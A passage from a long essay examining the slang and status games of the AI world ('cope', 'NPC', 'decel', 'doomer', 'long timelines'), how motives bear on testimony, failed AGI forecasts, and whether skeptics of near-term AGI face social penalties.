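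Lewis also gave the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his figures, not to study his psychology. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, and then they may help to explain the mistake once somebody has found it. Carl follows that order when he uses "cope", because he tries to show that a position has failed before he calls it that. People who just reply "that's cope" leave out the first step of showing that the position is wrong.

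A bad argument against a skeptic doesn't show that she is right. If AGI arrives next year, the man who shouted "cope" at her will have been right about AGI, even if she had good reasons to doubt it. People can also reject a false forecast for terrible reasons.

### What a motive does to testimony

Motives matter when people have to take somebody's word. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far off. She knows that skeptics would object to a short forecast 80 per cent of the time if AGI were far off, and only 10 per cent of the time if it were near. When she hears a skeptic object, her probability that AGI is far off rises, by Bayes' rule, from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent.

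Now suppose she learns that skeptics are so attached to their jobs that they would object 60 per cent of the time even if AGI were near. The same objection then raises the probability that AGI is not near only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent.

| How often skeptics object if AGI is near | Probability that AGI is far off, after an objection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% |
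| 90% | 47% |

At 80 per cent, skeptics object equally often whether AGI is near or far off, so their objection gives the listener no evidence either way, even with a motive that strong. It would be evidence that AGI is near only if skeptics objected more often when AGI is near than when it is far off, as in the last row. A believer in the grief theory could argue that skeptics do, because people get more frightened as the machines improve. But he would need evidence for this, and even then the effect in this example is tiny.

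Several biased skeptics can also provide more evidence than one. If a skeptic has an 80 per cent chance of objecting when AGI is far off and a 60 per cent chance when it is near, each objection multiplies the odds that AGI is far off by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or four-thirds. Five skeptics who made up their minds independently would raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent, but five who got their opinion from the same podcast might provide little more evidence than one.

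All of this applies to a skeptic's word, but listeners can check a skeptic's argument for themselves without knowing his state of mind. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth pointed out that METR's graph had few points on it. He added that if the line continued, AI would be able to do month-long tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031, which was too late to support predictions of superintelligence before 2030. Believers answered that AI would speed up AI research and bend the line upwards. Wyeth thought this was circular, since it assumed that the current kind of research leads to AGI. A commenter replied that much of the work in an AI laboratory consists of jobs that take less than a month, so automating those would speed up research long before AI could have important ideas of its own.

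Motive matters most when nobody outside can check a claim. If an employee of an AI company says that an unreleased model is close to AGI, her shares in the company are a good reason to discount the report. If a forecaster has a track record, that is usually a better guide than her motives. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said he had often tried to adjust his trust in people's forecasts by guessing what they wanted, and had found this easy to justify but "actively misleading".

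### A phrase that can end an argument

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton examined "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme that Westerners called brainwashing. He noticed that its language relied on what he called the thought-terminating cliché, a short, final-sounding phrase that was easy to memorise and served as "the start and finish of any ideological analysis". One of his examples was "bourgeois mentality", which people used to dismiss somebody's wish to express himself, explore other ideas or find some balance in a political judgement, without having to discuss whether the wish was reasonable.

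People can dismiss disagreement as denial by calling it "cope". They can use the word unchanged against a worry about jobs, a doubt about a graph or a complaint about bad prose.

The comparison is limited because Lifton was describing institutions that tried to control everything people heard, said and even confessed, while a skeptic in San Francisco can answer back, publish her reply and leave. Lifton also wrote that every group has some loaded language and that all systems of belief depend on it. He quoted the linguist Edward Sapir's remark that saying "he talks like us" amounts to saying that he is one of us, which could summarize much of the research on shibboleths.

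Whether "cope" ends an argument depends on what comes after it. Carl followed the word with about ten studies, which any reader could look up and dispute. A stranger on X who replies only "cope" has ended the exchange, at least for himself. Analyzing the word can't establish whether such replies lead skeptics to keep their opinions to themselves.

### The same explanation turned on believers

Skeptics are just as quick to attribute belief in AGI to a motive, usually money. When a member of an online science forum posted extracts from Rosenberg's article, another member looked up Rosenberg's job and announced "an obvious conflict of interest", arguing that because he ran an AI company, he was only trying to keep his own bubble inflated. The charge is plausible, but like Rosenberg's, it doesn't show that the other side is wrong, since AI was improving in December 2025 whether or not that benefited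 his company, Unanimous AI.

Fear of death is another motive often used to explain belief in AGI. Some people hope that AGI will cure ageing, and a sixty-year-old who hopes so has a strong motive to expect it within twenty years. Will Douglas Heaven draws on this idea when he compares AGI believers with the Arizona immortalists, and also on the suspicion that belief in AGI works like cult membership. Even Tim Tyler's 2009 comment about p(doom) offered an explanation based on motive.

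A gentler version came from a reader of Wyeth's post, who thought that fear keeps people's timelines short. The reader wrote that it is hard to stay calm when you believe AGI may arrive in two years and kill everyone, and that anxious people who mostly talk to one another make each other more anxious. This is the opposite of "cope", because it means people believe what frightens them. Together, the two theories can account for any opinion about AGI, since a comforting opinion can be put down to denial and a terrifying one to panic.

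Skeptics could likewise accuse anyone who expects AGI to end disease by 2030 of being on "hopium", the imaginary drug of people who are unrealistically optimistic. Grammarphobia found the word as early as 1870, when a British satirical weekly mocked a campaign against opiates as "The Band of Hope-ium". It disappeared for over a century, resurfaced in a 1988 book about the Jonestown cult and became more common in the 2000s, when a Chicago newspaper columnist applied it to Barack Obama's supporters.

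The same calculation works in this direction, with an executive's share options in place of a skeptic's fondness for her job. Stevens, who defended the skeptics, may have had a motive too. He wrote for a centre that promotes the idea that human beings are exceptional, so he would presumably be glad if machines never caught up. Any such motive has no bearing on whether denial and denialism are the same thing. Lewis saw that if both sides dismiss each other's arguments by pointing to motives, nobody will end up trusting reasoning at all.

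### Forecasts that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they plainly couldn't. Simon may have been too attached to his own field, but nobody needed to establish that to see that he was wrong.

Skeptics often bring up failures like this. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said he would be much more open-minded if believers regularly compared their forecasts with past failed prophecies and explained why the same blind spots couldn't affect them. A believer replied that the old prophets had mostly hoped for breakthroughs, whereas AI had progressed measurably, from simple chatbots to programs that carry out whole tasks, so skeptics should explain why that progress would stop. It has continued since then, which favours the believer but doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

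Some people who can hardly be in denial about powerful AI still doubt forecasts that it will arrive soon. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6 per cent, using its own more precise definition of the term. Redwood is a safety organisation that works on keeping powerful AI under control, so its staff routinely think about its arrival.

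Wyeth's own forecast is the best recent example of a skeptic getting it wrong. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task would take a human expert. In 2025 Wyeth suspected that much of the progress in language models was an illusion, caused by developers fitting their models to the tests. He expected this to become clear from METR's measurements before they reached eight hours, and he bet Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, that he was right.

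Wyeth had been arguing that language models hadn't produced any original insights. That September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof after several wrong attempts. Wyeth wrote that the case might not count, but that it was also possible he was "just on copium" and ought to admit he had been wrong.

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Within a couple of months, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about fourteen and a half hours. Wyeth conceded the bet and added a note to his old post saying that he seemed to have been wrong. He wrote that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not, and he changed his research plans accordingly. He suspected that optimism had corrupted his reasoning and kept him from seeing how capable the AI companies were.

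So anyone who accused Wyeth of coping in 2025 would have had a point, by his own account. But METR's measurement showed that the eight-hour forecast was wrong, which the accusation couldn't have done. Wyeth had said in advance that he would change his mind if METR's results held up, and he did, which is a good sign that he had been mistaken rather than in denial. In January, METR (2026) had warned that its figures came mostly from software and research tasks, that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Wyeth knew this, and said that the score wasn't his main reason for changing his mind.

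Wyeth conceded the bet in a message, congratulating Kokotajlo on being right and adding that both of them, of course, had hoped Kokotajlo would lose. Kokotajlo asked him to give the winnings to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people.

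## Names for outsiders and opponents: NPC, normie, decel, doomer

People who accuse someone of "cope" assume that person has seen the evidence. San Francisco's AI scene has other names for people who haven't noticed that AGI is coming, people who will lose their livelihoods to it, and people who want to slow it down. Jasmine Sun's *are you high-agency or an NPC?* (2025) explains most of these names, drawing on a year of Twitter posts and San Francisco parties.

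### People who haven't noticed

In a video game, an NPC does only what the designers have scripted. In 2018, 4chan users turned the term into a political insult, with a grey-faced cartoon of someone who repeats approved opinions. Sun's NPC starts the day with Starbucks and Spotify's algorithm, always votes Democrat without knowing why, and doesn't know that AGI is coming. Calling someone an NPC goes further than calling them ignorant, because it implies that they can't learn or change their mind and that there is no point in arguing with them.

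The NPC in Sun's portrait also works in tech. He has held the same job at a large company for seven years, gets a 5 per cent raise each year and spends it on a surfing trip to Hawaii. Used this way, the word ranks the ambitious above the contented within the industry.

The matching compliment is "high-agency", which describes someone who takes initiative and assumes there is a way around obstacles. Sun gives the example of a person who gets a dream job by emailing strangers, and says it is even more high-agency to quit that job and grow strawberries. Some of the tech elite have used the term since the mid-2010s. Sun thinks it took off because language models had made knowledge easy to get, so people admired initiative instead. In 2025 she called agency a "human moat" because AI agents could barely share a Google Doc without help, but they have since become far more capable.

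"Normie" is short for "normal person". People recovering from addiction had long used it for those who could drink without trouble when imageboard users applied it to people with ordinary tastes and social lives. It is milder than "NPC" because it implies conventional habits rather than a lack of independent thought. An engineer who wonders how normies will react to a new model may just mean the general public.

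Neither word fits an informed skeptic. A professor who has worked on machine learning for twenty years and expects AGI in fifty is clearly aware of the subject. Someone who calls her an NPC must mean that she repeats what her colleagues think, but that could be equally true of an engineer who came to expect AGI soon because of the people at work.

### People who will lose out

In 1963, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into debates about American poverty to describe people whom economic change had shut out of work. The AI scene uses "permanent underclass" for people whom machines would shut out of work for good. In the summer of 2025, Sun's Twitter feed was full of talk about escaping it.

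The phrase describes people's prospects, not their intelligence or opinions, since a brilliant person who saw AGI coming could still end up poor. The economic argument behind it is that AI raises the returns to capital rather than labour, because anyone who can pay for more computing power can put more machines to work. Companies that make profits without large payrolls also depend less on their workers, who lose bargaining power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which a government that lives off oil has little reason to look after its citizens.

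The phrase is closer to a disputed forecast than an insult. Sun points out that people who use it assume there will be winners and losers, when AGI might instead make nearly everyone richer. "Permanent" is an even bolder assumption, because it rules out any later election or tax that would share the gains.

### Opponents

"Decel" comes from the effective accelerationists, whose own label, e/acc, appeared on Twitter in 2022 as a play on "effective altruism". Sun admires how the insult joins "decelerationist" to "incel", and she calls it an all-purpose slur for anyone who wants more than zero regulation of technology. It means someone who wants AI slowed, but the echo of "incel" also suggests that this person is bitter and wants to hold back more successful people.

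In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilisation. In 2018, 4chan users gave the name to a cartoon of a depressed young man with a cigarette. The word therefore suggests a gloomy temperament as well as a gloomy forecast, although someone can make such a forecast without being depressed.

Sun wrote in the glossary that being a decel or a doomer is "the lowest-status thing a person can be". She argues this is because Silicon Valley's quarrelling factions still share a belief in technology, markets, and brilliant individuals free of collective control. Decels and doomers seem to doubt all three, and want bureaucrats to slow everything down. They also look weak, and Sun mentions hunger strikers outside AI companies who were "too soft to make it two weeks".

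She was partly imitating the people she described, and the ranking is one observer's impression. But she made a similar point seriously in her June 2026 interview with Qureshi, saying that accelerationists think of doomers as people who would have stayed peasants and never allowed the Industrial Revolution. Founders gain status by building something provocative. For example, the company Mechanize advertises that it will automate all human labour, and Cluely has used the slogan "Cheat on everything".

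Sun worries that treating caution as low-status keeps "very impressionable young people" out of safety work. This is plausible, since people starting a career care what their friends admire, but she gives no figures. Technical safety research seems to carry less stigma than campaigning for a slowdown, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the dangers of AI.

### Contempt or anxiety?

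Sun reads much of this slang as a sign that the speakers are anxious about their own status. She compares it to Chinese slang such as "tangping", or "lying flat", which observers study for signs of strain that headlines about China's industrial power don't show. In San Francisco, where "we aren't supposed to feel fear", joking may be the easiest way to admit being afraid.

In her anecdotes, even rich people there feel poor. A venture capitalist told her she was "lower class" for earning $180,000 a year, then complained that he was invited to weekends in Greek villas but couldn't afford to host them. A young man at a book club was ashamed that his OpenAI bonus would be only $300,000 because he had missed the million-dollar tier.

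A simpler reading is that people who call others NPCs look down on them. If so, they should use such words only for other people, and should go on using them after they have made their fortunes. If they are anxious instead, they should also apply the words to themselves, and the least secure should use them most.

"Permanent underclass" fits Sun's reading well, because people mostly talk about how they themselves will escape it. "NPC" is less clear. One of Sun's readers replied, "I'm a high agency NPC", but her portrait of the man with the surfing trip is mostly scornful. "Decel" looks like plain contempt, since presumably few accelerationists fear becoming decels. In experiments by Brown, Anicich and Galinsky, low status led people to choose more jargon, which gives Sun some indirect support, but the experiments didn't test insults. A person can also feel both fear and contempt. Someone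 who quit a steady job to found a company, and isn't sure it was wise, may be especially scornful of colleagues who stayed.

Sun says the talk of a permanent underclass is "mostly jokes", but the worry behind it is real. She told Qureshi that the vast majority of people she knows in the AI industry expect mass job losses within a few years. "Decel" is a pun that accelerationists use seriously. Nobody has counted how many of these posts are serious, and counting them would be difficult because readers can disagree about whether a post is a joke or an insult.

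### Doomers who are AGI-pilled

Many doomers are AGI-pilled, as Timothy B. Lee said of Nate Soares. Accelerationists still rank them at the bottom of the scene, so expecting AGI soon is not enough to give someone standing among accelerationists.

| | Expects AGI soon | Doubts that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants AI to speed up** | AGI-pilled, e/acc | No settled name |
| **Wants AI to slow down** | AGI-pilled, doomer, decel | Decel |

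This vocabulary has no specific label for a skeptic who likes technology but thinks AGI is far off. Opponents who want to insult her have to use a general term, "NPC" or "cope".

"Doomer" can even be a criticism of people who expect AGI too soon. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another and models were specialising in different skills. He granted that AI was improving strongly and, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports, that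 the situation could change.

A skeptic who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with most of that post. But Sacks's argument had a gap, because a close race between companies doesn't rule out a dangerous AI, and someone may fear five companies will each build one.

People who worry about AI rank one another differently. In Marantz's account, a guest at Katja Grace's dinner in Berkeley put his p(doom) above 80 per cent, apparently without losing anyone's respect. Guests at an accelerationist party across the bay might have laughed at him. Sun says people in AI safety wish they had an insult "half as sticky" for their opponents.

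Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is hard to place in either camp. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than before, yet Fortune (2026) reports that he rejects the label "doomer". He may reject it because he also expects great benefits from AI, because the word would damage him, or quite possibly for both reasons.

### "Doomer" in Washington

Sacks was using such language in public before his August post. Around June 2025, days after an AI leader warned that unemployment could reach 20 per cent, he told an Amazon conference in Washington that it would be easier for AI to replace parts of jobs than whole ones. The headline of Struyk's CNN report, *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*, extends "doomer" to people worried about work. By that definition, most of Sun's contacts in the AI industry would also be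 doomers, because they expect mass job losses.

Companies used the word too. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) quotes Nvidia's statement of 4 September 2025, issued while Congress was considering a bill to give American buyers first option on its AI chips. Nvidia used the phrase to describe an earlier restriction on chip exports that it didn't want revived. But people can support export controls without fearing extinction. Jim Banks, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the Senate, argued that American chips shouldn't go to America's enemies.

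In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money, more than $1 billion in total, to a few donors linked to effective altruism. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

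The donations are a fair subject for scrutiny, but they can't explain the poll results by themselves, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reason to doubt the theory. Most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, he said, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. If the billionaires' campaign had brainwashed the public, most people would presumably worry about extinction too.

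By January 2026, "doomer" could cover almost any pessimist about AI. In a report on Sacks, who had warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) described the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good. A teacher who thinks chatbots are ruining education could fit that description without having thought about superintelligence.

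Then the government itself became worried about AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column from about May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to break into computers that officials discussed reviewing new models before release. Trump had scrapped a similar Biden-era policy on returning to office. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that the doomer industrial complex now included federal agencies. Sun told Qureshi the following month that "doomer" had been an "extremely effective insult" in Washington. The insult may well have discredited individuals, but officials still changed their minds once a model alarmed them.

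On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and told a conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, calls this a campaign against "AI doomerism", but that is the reporter's term, not Trump's. Many apparent official uses of "doomer" are likewise journalists' wording, so a count of official uses has to exclude them.

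Later that month, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, claiming that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo named Amodei as a founder of the movement and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to effective altruists' interest in animal welfare. It also mentioned veganism and abortion. Amodei has said he isn't a member of the movement.

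Who gets called a doomer depends partly on whom the speaker already dislikes. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for slowing AI down that month, but Trump's allies treated Amodei as the face of doomerism. Curi and Caputo's sources said his politics made him an easy target, and one senior official said he was "a little too weird" for Trump.

### What skeptics call believers

On the day Trump called the fears a hoax, The Intercept published a left-wing attack on the same warnings. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

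A "booster" is someone who promotes AI too eagerly, often for gain. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026) uses the phrase "boosters and doomers (often, the same people)". The description fits an executive who promotes a product and warns that it might kill everyone, because both messages make the product sound powerful. It doesn't fit Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks.

Monroe's essay, published on 9 September 2026, soon after the release of GPT-6 Astra, uses religious language. In Monroe's account, "true believers" in AGI treat a request for evidence as a departure from the catechism and punish it with an inquisition. Monroe names several researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who have faced a growing number of personal attacks online. Monroe links to their accounts for examples, but gives no evidence for the claim that companies "surely" organised some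 of the attacks.

According to Monroe, believers mostly think what the companies tell them, and they lash out because they can't accept that AI is approaching hard limits. People in San Francisco make the same accusations with "NPC" and "cope". The accusations are no better as arguments when aimed at believers, and Astra's test scores were some evidence against the hard limits.

"AI bro" is an insult about a person's manner more than his beliefs. It suggests a brash man with money and connections, who may have no opinion about AGI. Tina Nguyen (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive*, applies it to a group of officials that also includes a private equity billionaire, and calls powerful tech figures "broligarchs".

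Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" as an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share roots in eugenics and helped to inspire the pursuit of AGI. Others can check that historical claim, but the term is also a marker of membership among critics of AI, and it groups together people who disagree about nearly everything. "Clanker", the *Star Wars* insult, is usually aimed at machines, so it has little effect on anyone's standing.

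AI believers sometimes invent the skeptics they complain about. In March 2025 the journalist Max Read described a growing backlash against critics of AI, including a column in which Casey Newton, who runs Platformer, attacked the "AI is fake and sucks" crowd. Read had trouble identifying who belonged to it. Newton mentioned the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then admitted that Marcus didn't exactly say that. Nate Silver, who had accused left-wing intellectuals of "smug dismissiveness", seemed to be answering two tweets. One of Read's readers, a tech worker and proud "Luddite", said the caricature let Newton avoid the real objections. This reader accepted that the technology was real but objected to the industry's finances and to who would profit.

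Read did not admire AGI talk, but he also found the wholesale dismissal of AI on the social network Bluesky smug and annoying. He recalled intense criticism of people in creative fields who admitted to using AI. So skeptics can also make a belief embarrassing where they are the majority. They have less influence in San Francisco, where an engineer whom strangers on Bluesky call a booster can still get a job at OpenAI. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times, complained of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously", though a few months earlier he had reported that people at parties had asked him twice in one month whether he was "feeling the AGI".

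## What it costs to say that AGI is far off

Kevin Roose complained of a penalty for taking AGI seriously. Others complain that San Francisco penalises people who doubt that AGI is near, and that its vocabulary is partly to blame. Their complaint combines four claims:

1. The vocabulary gives everyone a default date for AGI.
2. It singles out people who expect AGI much later.
3. Those people lose invitations, jobs or attention.
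4. Some of them therefore shade their forecasts or keep quiet.

Any of these could be true without the next.

### What a "long" timeline is compared with

"Long" and "short" are relative, like "tall", which means one height for a child and another for a basketball player. When somebody calls a forecast long, the listener has to guess what the speaker considers normal.

Around 2021, a LessWrong user posted a question titled *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, asking what people with long timelines, meaning 20 years or more, expected from the next ten years. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to calling 20 years "long", which he thought favoured "a pretty radical position" and would make readers think most people agreed with it.

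The poster replied that if people could call this view "short timelines", then 20 years could be "long". The two then disagreed about what counted as a normal forecast. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The poster said that the people worth listening to had medians between two and 40 years away, and that people who said 50 or more were "pretty silly" and rare among those who studied the question. Ngo answered that the most comprehensive investigation, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median of about 35 years and gave a 35 per cent chance that AGI was 50 or more years away. Surveys of machine-learning experts gave even later dates.

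The label "long" would have covered Cotra's own central estimate, so the published evidence supported Ngo's position. The poster was describing a circle of acquaintances. But the poster also had a point, because calling ten years "short" assumes some later date too. The poster offered to replace both words with numbers, and Ngo agreed. The poster then edited the question and recommended that everyone use numbers.

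In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that people still frame the question of when AGI will arrive as a debate between short and long timelines, though the dates those words refer to have changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in a 2025 essay that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30. She recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had a better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Ord writes that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A forecaster who has predicted 2036 since 2016 could therefore have gone from having short timelines to having long ones without changing her forecast.

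The default also varies by group. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter, replying to a post called *Consider chilling out in 2028*, wrote that most of their acquaintances with "reasonably short timelines" thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. A reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only in tech circles. The reader said that two months earlier somebody had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. The physicists had laughed, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that they might not know the latest AI, but added that people in tech might not know physics.

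The jargon passes on a group's existing assumption about when AGI will arrive. A newcomer who hears people call 20 years "long" learns which answers they regard as normal, possibly before hearing any argument for them. The jargon can't explain why the assumed date is so early in San Francisco, or why the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

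### "A long AI timelines guy"

A forecast that AGI is far off can become part of a person's reputation. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a writer who had publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines said he had started to feel that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". He hadn't intended this, and by then he had moved towards shorter timelines. His reputation may have come more from the bets than from the label, since people remember someone who puts money on an opinion.

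People with short timelines get a reputation too. Ord writes that people pick a side and "rub it in" when new evidence favours it. In his view, this hides how much the sides have in common. He uses Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, as an example. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he also sees a 24 per cent chance that it will arrive after the next two presidential terms, in 2037 or later. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years from now. He recommends having "broad" timelines, which is sensible advice but can be awkward to follow in social conversation.

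Andrej Karpathy tried to describe a position between the camps. On 18 October 2025, the day after telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents needed another decade, he wrote on X that his timelines were "5-10X pessimistic" compared with "your neighborhood SF AI house party", but optimistic compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reproduces the post. If Karpathy meant ten years for AGI, as reporters understood him, the partygoers expected it in one or two years. He was probably exaggerating, but his readers would have known the kind of party he meant.

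Calling a late date for AGI "pessimistic" assumes that AGI is good news and that people want it soon, so the word favours the accelerationists as well as the short forecast. Someone who thinks AGI may kill everyone would be relieved to have ten years. Karpathy seems to have noticed the problem, because he also wrote that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline". In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) describes it as slow for Silicon Valley, noting that Elon Musk had predicted AGI that year or the next and that Sam Altman expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030.

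Other words are more direct judgments of the forecaster. If "AGI-pilled" implies good reasoning, as roon wrote, and "cope" implies denial, then predicting a late date for AGI makes a person look like a poor reasoner or someone in denial. Karpathy's own phrase "AI deniers" also implies denial, in this case by people more doubtful than he was.

### Jobs, invitations and attention

First-hand accounts of people losing a job, a grant or an invitation because they said AGI was far off are hard to find. The closest is from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, on why he left the company. He believes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He told the Financial Times that Meta's new AI recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and that many people at the company would have liked him to stop saying so publicly. He said in the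 same interview that staying had become "politically difficult" (summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

LeCun had other grievances. Meta had made him report to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old he considered inexperienced, and he complained that product teams had chosen safer ideas over those of his researchers. He also may not think AGI is far off. He objected to one method of building it, and he hoped to have full-scale versions of his alternative within a few years.

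Investors didn't hold Yann LeCun's opinion against him. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Hardly anyone else could raise that much, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to an unknown engineer who called language models a dead end in a team meeting.

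LeCun thinks whole companies are under pressure to conform. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his argument that AI labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk doing anything different. He also said that people who are LLM-pilled "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized". But the pressure he describes comes from competition. A lab that chose another method and fell behind on the benchmarks would have trouble recruiting even if nobody used the word "pilled".

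In 2025 Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, complained of "a massive double standard" between skeptics and optimists. He wrote that skeptics face near-constant demands to prove themselves, while an optimist can write a whole New York Times feature about *AI 2027* without objection. He also said that boosters are "showered with panel invites", get access to executives and make headlines easily.

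This is plausible, since companies in most industries give more access to friendly reporters. But Zitron doesn't describe a specific withdrawn invitation, and he says he makes money from his writing and feels privileged to do so. He also mainly criticized the usefulness and finances of current AI, so a company might refuse him an interview without caring when he thinks AGI will arrive.

Some of the demands for proof were reasonable. Zitron wrote that AI agents "don't work at all" and would not replace coders. Within months, agents were doing most of Karpathy's coding. Zitron also relied on an MIT report that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, though Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that its findings didn't really support either the skeptics or the AGI-pilled. Luu's rule of thumb, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, is that people who say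 something can never happen are probably wrong when it is already happening. Optimists are sometimes scrutinised too. Luu had earlier checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including the AGI enthusiast Ray Kurzweil, and found that they were also generally wrong.

In 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that ten years earlier, someone who thought little about AGI because global poverty seemed much more important could still have led a university group, worked for an organisation that supports the movement or spoken for it in public. The commenter still considered this view reasonable but thought it now needed much more justification, because expert opinion about AI had changed.

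Another member replied that the change was mainly social, and that people in the movement paid little attention to the quality of the evidence and ignored or attacked those who disagreed. The member also harshly accused effective altruists of "awful" intellectual practices. Someone who disagreed answered politely that both near and distant dates for AGI were reasonable, and offered a token of recognition to anyone whom events proved right. Nobody in the exchange named a person who had lost a job, and the disputed opinion was about priorities rather than dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can still think it the most important problem in the world, and would presumably have less trouble getting hired than someone who does not.

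Loss of attention is harder to document than loss of a job, because people can ignore someone without saying so. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, whose writer joined the rationalists in 2011, describes colleagues who spoke respectfully to outsiders but showed through their actions, and in private, that they thought them "probably not relevant enough" to take seriously. The writer, who admits to past faults of their own, blamed years of trying to frighten people into action, and hoped that LessWrong would consider retiring "NPC" and "normie" by 2028. This insider's account is useful, but it concerns outsiders in general, many of whom had probably never predicted when AGI would arrive.

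### How people come to hide an opinion

Anyone who hides a forecast has a reason not to admit it. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and keeps certain views private. If she admits to hiding her opinion on a subject, she invites the suspicion she was trying to avoid. So one would expect few first-hand accounts whether many people were keeping quiet or hardly anybody was.

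In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this problem preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. People can misrepresent what they believe in the same way. Someone deciding whether to speak weighs the satisfaction of being honest against the harm to her reputation. Other people see only what she says in public, so her silence slightly increases the pressure on the next person. Kuran used the idea to explain how Communist governments in Eastern Europe could look secure and then collapse within months in 1989.

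An example adapted from Kuran shows how little it can take. Ten engineers at a laboratory all privately think that AGI is at least 20 years away. One will say so regardless. Each of the others will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have done so:

| | Number of colleagues who must speak first | Engineers who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
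| After one engineer grows bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

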